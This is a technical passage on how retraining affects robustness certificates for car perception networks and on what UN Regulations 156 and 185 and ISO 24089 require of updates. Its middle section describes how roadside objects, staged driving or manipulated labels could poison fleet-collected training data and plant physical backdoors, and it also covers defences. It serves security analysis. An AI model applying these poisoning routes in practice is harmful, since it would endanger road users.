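Full retraining can also substantially weaken smoothing certificates. Yan and colleagues' two ResNet-152 networks, which differed only in their starting weights, disagreed on 10.4% of ordinary images. If they disagreed as often on noisy copies, the radius in the example above would fall from 0.64 to 0.41. An image with a p_A of 0.6 would lose its certificate, because 0.6 − 0.104 is below one half.

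Most of these methods need a correspondence between neurons in the old and new networks, which a new architecture removes. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff compare neurons in matching positions, and IVAN's tree refers to particular ReLUs. VeryDiff can pad a narrower layer with zeros, but both networks need the same number of layers. Training from scratch can cause the same problem even if the architecture stays the same, because the new network may learn similar features in a different order. Comparing neurons by position can then produce a large bound on the networks' difference even if they behave alike.

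If an update adds a class, such as e-scooters, the old certificate contains no bound on the new class's score. The bridging inequality can still cover the incorrect classes from the old network, but the verifier has to prove separately that the e-scooter score stays below the correct class's score throughout the perturbation set.

Changing the input pipeline breaks the assumption that both networks receive the same tensor. If new resizing software moves every pixel by at most 1 brightness level, a certificate for changes of up to 8 levels still covers changes of up to 7 around the new tensor. But a colour-range error of 16 levels can put the new tensor outside the certified range, and the engineer then has to verify that tensor and its perturbation set from the beginning, even if every weight is unchanged.

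## Poisoning a retrained network through fleet data

When a manufacturer retrains a network on customers' driving data, outsiders gain some influence over the new weights, even without access to the training software. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the network misbehave. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks, lists poisoning methods that include putting adversarial examples in the training set and intercepting the data during collection.

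Nobody appears to have publicly documented such an attack on a manufacturer's production system. The available evidence comes from manufacturers' accounts of how they collect data, which show where an attacker could intervene, and from laboratory experiments on driving datasets.

### The fleet data loop

In a fleet data loop, customers' cars upload driving data, and the manufacturer retrains the network on it and sends the new version back to the cars in an over-the-air update.

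Cars record far more than the manufacturer can use, so software in the car selects what to upload. BMW began collecting video from customers' cars in Germany in April 2026 and is expanding the programme across Europe, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Is Using Customer Cars To Make Safety Systems Better* (2026). Participating cars continuously overwrite their recordings and keep at most 120 seconds of video when triggered by an event such as an emergency-braking warning or an obstacle on the road, like a lost object or a wild animal, according to BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data*. A press release from BMW (2026) also lists hard braking and sudden swerving by the driver as triggers.

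A trigger can also be a small classifier that detects one kind of scene. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, describes this design but does not establish what Tesla's cars do. The classifier takes the activations of an inner layer of the car's perception network and scores how likely the image is to show, for example, a tyre on the road. If the score exceeds a threshold, the car uploads the image. The classifier needs only a few hundred training examples, and the manufacturer can send it to cars without changing the driving software.

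Rivian's cars can upload a scene when the driver's path differs from the one the software predicted, according to Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*, a transcript of the company's December 2025 presentation. Rivian's chief executive, quoted in Fortune (2025), says the aim of this selection is to find "important and interesting events".

The manufacturer then searches the uploads for signs of weaknesses in the network. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Meteor, a system that looks for recurring failures, proposes a cause and retrieves similar scenes for training. A second system, Genario, generates synthetic versions of those scenes with different weather, lighting and obstacle positions.

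Large networks, too slow to run in a car, label most of the data. They label the vast majority of Rivian's training data. Elluswamy (2023) explained in a conference keynote that Tesla merges several cars' trips through one place into a 3D scene, and that offline networks then label the scene's lanes and traffic lights. Motional, which develops driverless taxis, compares the output of its offline network with that of the network in the car. Where the two disagree, Motional can use the offline network's output as training data.

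A retrained network has to pass tests. *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (phucnsp, 2020), a set of notes on Tesla's process, describes how engineers collect more images of failing scenes, retrain the network and extend the tests until it passes. They can then run it in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions in customers' cars without controlling them. NVIDIA notes that the mistakes logged in this mode also become training data. Rivian's equivalent, "apprentice mode", compares a new version with the human driver and the previous version over tens of millions of miles before release.

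The table shows what an attacker could influence at each stage.

| Stage | Someone who controls only roadside objects | Someone who controls one participating car |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Place an object that makes cars brake, swerve or recognise a rare scene | Brake or swerve on purpose near a chosen object |
| Selection | Repeat the object so that it resembles a recurring failure | Send many clips of the same kind |
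| Labelling | Use an object that the offline network misreads | Also tamper with sensor data, or drive a path that the network will imitate |
| Retraining | Only through the selected data | The same, unless cars train locally and send in weight updates |
| Silent trial | Remove the object until the trial is over | Keep the object out of other cars' sight |
| Release | Put the object back | Carry the object into traffic |

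### General degradation and physical backdoors

An attacker may want to make the network worse in general, for instance by corrupting many lane labels. This takes a lot of planted data, and a large loss of accuracy would show up in ordinary tests or in the silent trial.

A backdoor tied to a physical object is harder to notice because the network behaves normally until the object appears. It already works in the full-precision model, unlike the quantization-activated backdoors described earlier.

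*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduced this attack for lane markings. The trigger is a pair of traffic cones in the adjacent lane, close to the boundary. The attacker inserts the cones into selected training images. Later, two real cones in the same arrangement make the network misjudge the lane boundaries once the car is within a certain distance. Cones are common on roads, but a check of widely used traffic datasets did not find this arrangement.

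A moving car sees the cones from changing angles and in changing light. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) criticises earlier attacks for assuming that viewpoint and conditions are fixed, and designs triggers to tolerate changes in both. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses an image generator to draw triggers that look natural in the road scene. It also analyses how a trigger's position in the image affects the attack's success, and tests both digital and physical attacks.

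*BadDepth* (2025) puts the trigger on a vehicle. The attack targets a network that estimates distance from a single camera, and aims to make the marked vehicle disappear from the depth map while the rest of the scene stays correct. The attacker doesn't need to know the network or control its training, and only has to get a developer to download a poisoned dataset. An attacker who wanted to plant the same trigger through BMW's fleet would probably have to keep it off the licence plate, because the cars obscure plates before uploading the video.

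In all these experiments, the attacker edits a dataset directly. They show that networks for driving tasks can learn physical triggers, but they don't measure how many roadside objects an attacker would need in order to plant a trigger through data collected by customers' cars.

### How selection concentrates planted scenes

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker planted. A fleet records so much ordinary driving that this share would be negligible if the manufacturer sampled at random, but choosing recordings selectively can raise it considerably.

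Suppose a fleet passes 100 million scenes in a day, and 1,000 of them (0.001%) show a planted object. If the triggers select one in a thousand ordinary scenes and half of the planted ones, the cars upload about 100,000 ordinary scenes and 500 planted ones, so planted scenes make up about 0.5% of the uploads. If the manufacturer then adds those 500 clips to a set of 10,000 obstacle images, they make up almost 5% of that set.

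A feature described in Tesla's patent could raise the share further. When enough cars send images of the same kind from one place, the server can request that other cars nearby run the same classifier. It can also request images that score below the threshold. Staff may review the uploads and discard images that don't show the object they wanted, but a real tyre that an attacker left on the road would pass this review.

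Mobileye's search for recurring failures gives some protection against a single staged scene. An attacker who repeats the scene could still make it look like a genuine weakness, and Genario might then generate synthetic versions of it. But those versions could also weaken the attack, since a simulator places each object itself and can therefore label it correctly.

### Wrong labels without editing any labels

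An attacker at the roadside cannot change a label directly but can try to fool the network that assigns it. Suppose a printed patch makes the offline network overlook a parked van, while the network in the car still detects it. Motional's rule selects the clip because the two networks disagree, and it uses the offline network's output as the training label. Retraining then teaches the car's network to overlook the van. The rule would not select a clip in which the patch fooled both networks, because they would agree, so it favours clips in which the car's network was right and the label is wrong.

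The rule still makes sense for ordinary scenes, because the offline network can use earlier and later frames and is usually more accurate. Tesla merges trips from several cars, which makes the network harder to fool because a patch has to work from several viewpoints. A lidar measures distance with laser light, so it detects the van's shape regardless of what is printed on it. Rivian plans to fit one to its R2 and use those cars as a source of accurate labels.

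If a network learns to imitate human driving, the driven path acts as a label. The owner of one car could swerve every time they pass a certain pair of cones. Because the swerve differs from the predicted path, it triggers an upload and may then become a training example. Rivian also ranks possible paths by road rules. In its example, a full stop behind the line ranks above a more human-like rolling stop. Such a ranking would penalise a swerve across a solid line but might accept a small one within the lane.

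In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. For example, an attacker could put the same yellow square on many 80 km/h signs, which the manufacturer correctly labels as 80. The retrained network may come to treat the square as evidence for 80, and the attacker can then stick one on a 30 km/h sign to try to make the network read it as 80. The network is unlikely to learn the square from signs it can already read, so dirty or half-hidden signs would suit the attacker better. A search for difficult scenes also selects this kind of image.

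### Federated training

In federated training, cars send weight updates instead of video. This design differs from the central data collection that BMW, Rivian, Tesla and Mobileye describe.

Someone who controls one car can send the server any update. If the server averages 1,000 updates, an attacker who wants to move the weights by Δ can send 1,000·Δ. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each update to c, so one car moves the average by at most c/1,000. In the federated attack that Hong and colleagues simulated, 5% of the participants were malicious, which would be 50,000 cars in a fleet of a million.

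The limit does not stop an attacker who plants objects by the roadside, because many uncompromised cars would learn from the same scene. The scene would also be harder for the manufacturer to discover, since the images never leave the cars.

### Why a regression suite misses the backdoor

A backdoored network can pass every case in a regression suite if none of them contains the trigger. If the trigger is an arrangement of cones that occurs by chance in one scene per million, a suite of 6,000 independent cases has about a 0.6% chance of including it.

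Running adversarial attacks on the cases adds little. A search that changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels cannot add the image of two cones to the road. A patch search might find something that resembles the trigger, but strong patches also exist for networks without a backdoor, so the result would be hard to interpret. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark for automated driving, includes backdoor attacks among its scenarios, but a fixed benchmark cannot contain a trigger that an attacker invents later.

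A silent trial over tens of millions of miles is more likely to encounter the trigger by chance. But the few resulting errors could easily go unnoticed among ordinary disagreements between the software and the driver.

The test suite can also be poisoned. In phucnsp's account of Tesla's process, the tests grow with the training data, and Karpathy's patent mentions using fleet data for both training and validation. If a planted clip enters the suite with a wrong label, the backdoored network passes that test and a correct network fails it.

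### Defences

For each clip, the manufacturer can store the place and time of recording, the version of the labelling network, and the releases trained on it. These provenance records cannot show whether somebody staged the scene, but if someone later finds a planted object, engineers can use them to remove the related clips and retrain. BMW may share recordings with selected partners, so those partners have to remove the clips as well.

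Limiting each vehicle's uploads reduces how much poisoned data one owner can plant. The patent's example is at most one upload every 30 minutes, which still allows 48 a day. Enforcing the limit on the server is awkward because BMW deletes the vehicle identification number shortly after the upload, and Rivian says it does not associate recordings with that number. A server could still count uploads per vehicle without storing which clips came from which vehicle.

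Limiting the number of clips accepted per vehicle does not help when 1,000 different cars each record the same roadside object once, but a limit per place does. BMW already uses GPS positions to avoid duplicate recordings of the same location. If the manufacturer accepts 20 clips per place, an attacker has to put objects in 25 places to plant 500 clips. The attacker can get around this limit by putting the object on a moving vehicle, because cars will then record it in many places.

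Outlier filtering conflicts with the purpose of the loop. Motional searches its data for rare road users, such as racing trikes and people in feathered costumes on the Las Vegas Strip, and a filter that discards unusual images would remove them too. A more promising approach is having a person review any clip whose label conflicts with lidar data or with another car's view of the same object.

Ensembles trained on separate data can provide a provable limit. The manufacturer divides the clips into k groups by a fixed rule, trains one network on each group, and lets the networks vote. A planted clip can affect only the network trained on its group, and changing one vote narrows the lead by at most 2. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change as long as the number r of affected networks satisfies

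2r < n₁ − n₂.

If 50 networks vote 38 to 9, the lead is 29, so changing any 14 of them can't change the result. If the rule assigns clips to groups at random, 500 planted clips will probably reach all 50 groups, and the guarantee doesn't cover the attack. If it assigns all clips from one region to the same group, an attacker has to plant objects in at least 15 regions to change the result.

The proof requires the networks to be independent. A shared labelling network retrained on fleet data breaks this condition, because a planted clip could change labels in every group. Shared starting weights trained on all the clips also break it. Each network also learns from only a fiftieth of the data, and running all 50 on every camera frame would take far more computation than running one.

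Held-out trusted data gives the manufacturer a reference that outsiders cannot influence, because the manufacturer's own test vehicles record it, people label it, and it contains no fleet clips. It can reveal general degradation and errors in the labelling network but, like any other test set, it cannot reliably reveal unknown triggers.

The training data can help with that blind spot, because a trigger planted through the fleet has to appear in the data the manufacturer collects before retraining. Engineers can look for objects and arrangements that are much more common in the new fleet data than in the trusted data, place them in trusted scenes, and check whether the predictions change. They can also retrain without the clips from a suspicious place and compare the two networks on those clips. Both checks depend on finding the right candidate, and a pair of ordinary traffic cones may not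 stand out among millions of clips.

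## What UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089 require for a retrained network

A manufacturer that sends a retrained network to cars on the road must meet legal requirements for the update, mainly those in UN Regulation 156. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) reprints the text for the EU and notes that only the UN original is legally binding.

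The definitions in UN Regulation 156 cover neural networks, although the regulation does not mention them. The English text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction". A network's weights are digital data, so a package that replaces them is a software update.

The dates from which the EU applies Regulation 156 depend on the type of vehicle. For trailers, *What is R156?*, by the brake manufacturer Haldex, gives July 2024 for new type approvals and July 2026 for new registrations. For cars, Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed July 2022 and July 2024 in a presentation on the new UN rules, but described the timing for Regulation 156 as still under preparation. The EU updated its approval framework in 2022. According to IGARR's *EU* (2022), the new act states that manufacturers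 should set up a software update management system as part of conformity of production, the checks that new vehicles still match the approved type.

### The management system and the vehicle type

A manufacturer needs two separate approvals. One covers the company's software update management system (SUMS), the processes by which it prepares, checks, records and delivers updates. An approval authority assesses these processes and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can reassess them at any time and withdraw the certificate if they no longer comply. If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals stay valid.

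The other approval is for the vehicle type. The authority, or a test organisation working for it, examines a sample vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The tests cover the update mechanism, for example whether the car can recover from an interrupted installation, but not how well a network detects pedestrians.

New weights rarely affect the approval under Regulation 156 itself. Two vehicles belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential design of the update process, and retraining changes neither. But new weights can affect the car's approvals under other regulations, such as those for emergency braking or driver assistance, and Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to determine whether they do.

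### How an RXSWIN works

An RX software identification number (RXSWIN) links an approval to the software it depends on. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so a car can have one RXSWIN for steering under Regulation 79 and another for emergency braking under Regulation 152. The manufacturer chooses the identifier and keeps a register of the software it covers. For each update, the register lists the software versions before and after, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. The data is usually a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes when the file changes.

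An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port. Under the original version of the regulation, a manufacturer can choose not to store RXSWINs on the vehicle, but must then declare the software versions to the authority and update the declaration whenever they change.

A change to approval-relevant software requires a new RXSWIN only if it leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run different weights, so the RXSWIN alone is not enough to identify the network that a robustness test covered. The register identifies that network if the manufacturer hashes the compiled file and not just the weights.

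### Duties that new weights trigger

Paragraph 7.1.1 lists the processes that a SUMS must contain. The table applies the most relevant ones to a perception network.

| Paragraph | What the manufacturer has to check | Example for a retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1.1.5 | Which other systems depend on the updated one | Braking and steering functions that use its detections |
| 7.1.1.7 | Whether the update suits each car's last known hardware and software | The camera and chip for which the engineers compiled it |
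| 7.1.1.8 | Whether the update affects an approved system or its approval parameters | A change in the speed range of lane centring |
| 7.1.1.9 | Whether it adds, alters or enables functions | Braking for a new class of object |
| 7.1.1.10 | Whether it affects anything else needed for safe operation | A slower network that delays another program on the same chip |

Under paragraph 7.1.1.9, the manufacturer also has to consider whether entries in the approval file need changing and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". The regulation does not define "cover", but a plausible reading is that old results still cover the vehicle if it would pass the same tests again. A stricter reading, on which a test covers only the network it was run on, is less plausible because any new weights would then invalidate the results. Manufacturers could hardly ever change approval-relevant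 software without an extension, yet the RXSWIN rule presupposes that they can. Being able to pass the same tests again is a weaker condition than the one for a robustness certificate, which a tiny change in the weights can invalidate.

Paragraph 7.1.2 of UN Regulation 156 requires a record of every update. The record must state the update's purpose, the affected systems, which of them have type approval, and whether the manufacturer sought approval for the update. It must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation. The regulation does not prescribe the tests, but the manufacturer must show the authority that its verification and validation processes are appropriate.

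The manufacturer also has to protect the update against tampering before and during delivery. Before installation, the manufacturer has to be able to tell the driver what the update is for, which functions it changes, how long it will take and what will be unavailable during installation. Afterwards, the manufacturer has to be able to report whether it succeeded.

ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), which explains India's standard for software updates, illustrates how an assessment works. A manufacturer can show compliance through documents, presentations or an audit, and should agree on the format with the test agency beforehand. Before the first update to a registered vehicle, the manufacturer needs a valid approval for its update process and a valid SUMS relevant to the vehicle type.

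### When an approval has to change

Regulation 156 sets no threshold for retraining, such as a share of changed weights or a drop in accuracy. The manufacturer compares the update with the parameters in the regulation that applies to each affected system. If the approval no longer describes the system correctly, the manufacturer applies for an extension, which amends the existing approval. If the system no longer belongs to the approved type, the manufacturer needs a new approval. If neither is the case, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update without an extension or a new approval.

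The manufacturer therefore decides first whether a retrained network affects an approval, and an authority may see the reasoning only in a later audit. If an engineer wrongly concludes that it does not, they can release the network without any outside test.

If the update process itself changes, Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance or documentation. The authority can accept the modification under the existing approval or require a further test report.

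Updates to cars already on the road raise another problem, because type approval concerns vehicles before sale, while national law governs registered ones. In 2021, Zastrow said these national laws still had to be harmonised. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises documents from the UN working parties, the discussion was still going on. One proposal would let manufacturers apply for new approvals that distinguish the software of registered vehicles from that of new ones. It would also let them extend an approval for a software update after the vehicle goes out of production.

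### A retrained lane and object network

Suppose a car has a driver control assistance system approved under UN Regulation 171, which has been in force since 22 September 2024 (United Nations, 2024). The system helps with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Its network for detecting lanes and objects also provides input to automatic emergency braking (Regulation 152) and emergency lane keeping (Regulation 178). The manufacturer has retrained the network on fleet data and wants to replace version 4.1 with version 4.2.

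The impact assessment starts with these three systems. The assistance system keeps its speed range and other approved parameters. Because version 4.2 places lane lines slightly differently, the engineers repeat the steering tests from the approval, and the car passes. They do the same for emergency lane keeping. In both cases they conclude that the approval still holds and record why.

Emergency braking needs more than this, because version 4.2 recognises e-scooters and the car now brakes for them. This alters a function of the approved vehicle, so the manufacturer contacts the authority that approved the braking system. Suppose the authority requires an additional test and then grants an extension. The register would change as follows:

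| Approval | Network version | RXSWIN before | RXSWIN after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver control assistance | 4.1 → 4.2 | A1 | A1 |
| Emergency braking | 4.1 → 4.2 | B1 | B2 |
| Emergency lane keeping | 4.1 → 4.2 | C1 | C1 |

All three systems use the same new weights, but only one identifier changes.

Next, the manufacturer completes its verification and validation on the compiled build, including any robustness regression test in its test plan. Suppose version 4.2 withstands more attacks overall but fails on 2% of the pedestrians that version 4.1 handled correctly under attack. If the approval file contains no test with attacked images, this loss does not trigger an extension under Regulation 156. The manufacturer still has to decide whether its own release criteria allow the loss and whether it can truthfully confirm that the update passed.

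The manufacturer then checks which cars can receive the update. Of 100,000 cars, 97,000 might run version 4.1 on the current computer. Another 2,000 missed the previous update and need version 4.1 first, because the package contains only the files that have changed since that version. The last 1,000 have an older computer that requires a separate build. That build can round differently, so the engineers need to test it before including those cars.

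Before release, the manufacturer signs the package so that each car can reject an altered file. Drivers receive a notice that mentions the new reaction to e-scooters. Emergency braking is unavailable during installation, so the update starts only when the car is parked. The car must also have enough power to finish the update or recover from a failure. If the update fails, the car returns to version 4.1 or enters a safe state. A car that returns to version 4.1 must also keep B1 as its braking identifier so that the identifier matches the software.

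### The same weights with a new compiler

Some months later, the manufacturer rebuilds version 4.2 with a newer compiler and leaves the weights unchanged. On the English wording of Regulation 156, the rebuilt program is an update. That text defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, "including a change of the configuration parameters", which can include such changes without requiring them. The Spanish text in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), could suggest that the regulation does not apply. It describes the new version as involving a change to the configuration parameters, and a new compiler need not change any. The binding UN text should settle the matter.

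| Step | Retrained weights | Same weights, new compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Register | New version and hash | New version and hash |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Likely change in function | Braking for e-scooters | None intended |
| Extension | For emergency braking | Probably none |
| RXSWIN | B1 becomes B2 | All stay the same |
| Verification and validation | Required | Required |
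| Notice to the driver | New braking behaviour | Purpose, with no intended change in function |

The same procedural duties apply to both updates, but a manufacturer can easily treat the rebuild as a formality because the weights are identical. Different rounding in the compiled program can change which objects the car detects, so an engineer needs evidence from that program before writing "no functional change" in the impact assessment.

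If the two builds detect the same objects in replayed scenes from the approval tests, engineers have good reason to conclude that the old approval results still apply to the car. They need to check adversarial images separately, although Regulation 156 does not specifically require this.

### The 01 series of amendments

The World Forum, the UN body that adopts vehicle regulations, approved a revision of Regulation 156 at its session of 10–14 November 2025. The revision, called the 01 series of amendments, updates the rules on RXSWINs. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records 42 votes in favour, none against and no abstentions, although 43 parties were present.

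Under the original version, the RXSWIN rules apply "where a vehicle type uses RXSWIN". The revision began with a proposal to make the identifier mandatory. A later paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, interprets the 01 series as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when it updates registered vehicles, except for systems it does not plan to update. In the worked case, all three systems would need an RXSWIN.

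Amendments adopted in November usually take effect around the middle of the following year. The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) is a formal notice to the contracting parties about amendments to the regulation, and the UN's status document for vehicle regulations gives the binding date of entry into force. The best-known transition date, 2028, comes from an early draft of April 2024, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024). The draft would have allowed countries to phase out first registrations of vehicles without RXSWINs by then. Manufacturers should plan around the deadline in the adopted text, not the one in the draft.

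The certificate and the manufacturer's declaration also have to identify the version of the regulation they apply to, because a SUMS may need new processes to comply with the 01 series. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports that the working party on automated vehicles sent the World Forum a matching supplement to the original version for a vote in June 2026.

An interpretation document accompanies the regulation and explains what evidence a manufacturer can offer for each requirement. The first version dates from 2021, and a revision to match the 01 series went to the World Forum's session of 22–26 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), the revision is non-mandatory guidance and refers to ISO 24089:2023 for support. Its topics include assessing how an update affects compliance, documenting the update and notifying the user. A recommendation to repeat robustness tests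 would therefore not bind a manufacturer if it appeared only in this document.

### Disputes at the working parties

Governments and manufacturers still disagree about where RXSWIN rules belong. In April 2026, France proposed adding them to 15 regulations, including those for steering, emergency braking and driver control assistance, and a version from May covered 13. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, would drop a planned requirement that vehicles approved under Regulation 171 also comply with the 01 series. If the working parties accept it, the car in the worked case would not come under the 01 series just because of its assistance system.

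OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, doubts that RXSWIN rules in every regulation would add much. In a discussion reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), it warned of a circular reference between Regulation 156 and the other regulations. France replied that the World Forum had set no specific deadline, but asked the working party to carry out the Forum's request in a timely manner.

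It is also unsettled whether manufacturers will have to keep declaring every new software version. The paper that interprets the 01 series proposes ending this duty, on the grounds that each regulation's own approval documents would contain the version. The original duty covers every version change when RXSWINs are not held on the vehicle, so it would apply to a new build even if no approval needs an extension. Without the duty, an authority may learn of such a build only by inspecting the manufacturer's register.

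Manufacturers that work with several authorities may have to get their SUMS certificate and type approval from the same one. Germany proposed this rule after a case in which different authorities had issued the two. In an April 2026 paper, the UK objected that a management system covers the whole company and that other management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality, have no such rule. By May, however, the UK was one of five countries behind an amendment to the same effect. As described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), the amendment would require an authority to refuse type approval if another authority had issued the SUMS certificate.

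### ISO 24089 and the worked case

ISO 24089:2023 is an international standard for software update engineering in road vehicles. *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, calls it the closest applicable standard to Regulation 156. The standard adds more detailed processes, but following it does not replace a SUMS certificate or a type approval.

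ISO 24089 sets requirements for the organisation, the individual project, the update infrastructure, the vehicle, the update package and the update campaign. The table shows how they apply to version 4.2.

| Level in ISO 24089 | Task for the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Assign responsibility for update decisions and audit the processes |
| Project | Plan the update and adapt the general processes to it |
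| Infrastructure | Store vehicle configurations and distribute the build securely |
| Vehicle | Ensure that the car can check, install and recover from the update |
| Package | Assemble version 4.2, identify its contents and test the package |
| Campaign | Select the cars, inform users, monitor results and deal with failures |

These tasks also apply to the rebuild with a new compiler. For the package, the engineers would record the compiler version and the compiled file, because the weights alone would not distinguish the two builds.

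ISO 24089 covers the preparation and delivery of updates but leaves the development of vehicle functions, including the training of a perception network, to other standards. A manufacturer can therefore assemble, verify and deliver an update package correctly even if the network in it has lost its resistance to printed patches. The campaign records still help after such a failure because they show which cars received the network.

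### Whether robustness has to be measured again

Neither UN Regulation 156 nor ISO 24089 specifically requires a manufacturer to measure adversarial robustness again after retraining a network. Regulation 156 sets no perturbation size, attack method or pass mark, and ISO 24089 concerns the update process.

The best argument for a duty to retest robustness after retraining combines two checks: whether old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether verification and validation have been confirmed. Validation processes must also be appropriate, and an assessor could reasonably object to one that checks only accuracy, because retraining can destroy robustness while accuracy improves. But "appropriate" leaves room for judgement, and another assessor could accept the same process even if it included no attacked images.

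The duty is firmer if the manufacturer has committed itself to robustness tests. If its approved processes require such a test for every perception update, it cannot skip the test and still confirm that the update followed those processes. If the approval file for the assistance system relies on a robustness result, that result may no longer cover the car once the weights change. In both cases, the specific obligation comes from the manufacturer's own documents, which it can write more or less strictly.

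The security requirements do not close this gap, because they protect the update package, whereas an adversarial patch changes what the camera sees. The duty to prevent manipulation before the update process begins could arguably cover a tampered quantization tool, which alters the software before release. It is harder to apply to an object planted at the roadside, because planting it does not manipulate the package or the company's systems.

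A manufacturer could therefore release version 4.2 without testing it against adversarial attacks and still comply with Regulation 156, as long as the authority considered its validation adequate. Any stricter requirement has to come from rules on cybersecurity, automated driving or AI safety, such as UN Regulation 155 or ISO/PAS 8800.

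## Other vehicle rules that bear on updated networks

The new UN rules on automated driving come closer than UN Regulation 156 to requiring robustness evidence after an update, because they regulate how safely the car drives. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). Both apply to systems that can do the entire driving task under defined conditions, including systems that may hand control back to a human. They don't cover the driver control assistance system in the previous section's example, because its driver remains responsible throughout.

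The two texts differ in legal force. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that Regulation 185 is binding under a 1958 agreement on type approval, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, and each country decides how to write it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so sends the World Forum a written explanation, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety agency.

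Regulation 185 could take effect at the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object, and more than a fifth of them would have to do so to block the regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of about a month.

### A safety case instead of a pass mark

Regulation 185 sets few fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation told the World Forum that it relies less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on an audited safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring of cars in service.

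A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to release. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. One claim might be that the car still detects a pedestrian standing next to a printed patch, and the evidence might be patch tests on a particular build. If the network is then retrained, the claim stays in the safety case, but its evidence comes from tests of the old weights.

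Whether the manufacturer has to make such a claim depends on two general requirements. The safety case must show that the system is "free from unreasonable risk", and the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". An authority could argue that a careful human would not overlook a van because of a patch stuck on it. The manufacturer could answer that such patches are too rare to make the risk unreasonable, or that deliberate attacks fall under the cybersecurity approval. Regulation 185 therefore gives an authority grounds to ask for robustness evidence after an update, but it clearly requires the manufacturer to renew that evidence only if the safety case relies on robustness.

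An EU rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already requires the system to be free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime, which supports the same argument.

Under the requirements for test environments, manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) stresses that no single method is sufficient. According to UN News, virtual tools must also meet "strict credibility criteria". If a simulation runs the full-precision model, an assessor could fairly ask how the manufacturer knows that the deployed network behaves the same way. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes planned guidance on simulation credibility and on the authority's own confirmatory tests.

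### Updates and monitoring under Regulation 185

The safety management system must cover the whole life of the automated driving system. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, under one proposal for the guidance, assessors would verify that risk management "covers and is performed over the entire lifecycle". An auditor could therefore ask how the manufacturer checks a retrained network for lost robustness.

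It is less settled how large an update must be before an authority reassesses the system. The drafting group put "system updates and thresholds" on a list of later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. The UK has found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

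Mondaq also lists a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the key requirements. This would presumably rule out a car that altered its own weights on the road, but not central retraining on fleet data.

In-service monitoring can reveal an update that makes driving worse in general. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested two possible indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

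These indicators are much less useful for assessing robustness. If nobody places a patch on the road, a vulnerable version produces the same figures as a robust one. If a patch makes the network miss the vehicle ahead, any distance calculated from its output will be missing or wrong, so the monitor needs a second sensor such as radar.

Two proposals for later amendments could change what an authority can examine. Japan wants to discuss end-to-end systems, in which one model handles everything from camera image to driving decision. Such a system may have no separate list of detected objects to compare between versions, and Japan mentions problems with reproducibility and with finding the cause of an accident. The UK and its approval authority have considered separate approval for an automated driving system that a supplier sells to several carmakers. This would avoid repeated assessments,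 but they warn that legal responsibility could become unclear and that the supplier might withhold information. A carmaker worried about a planted backdoor would need that information.

### Cybersecurity under UN Regulation 155

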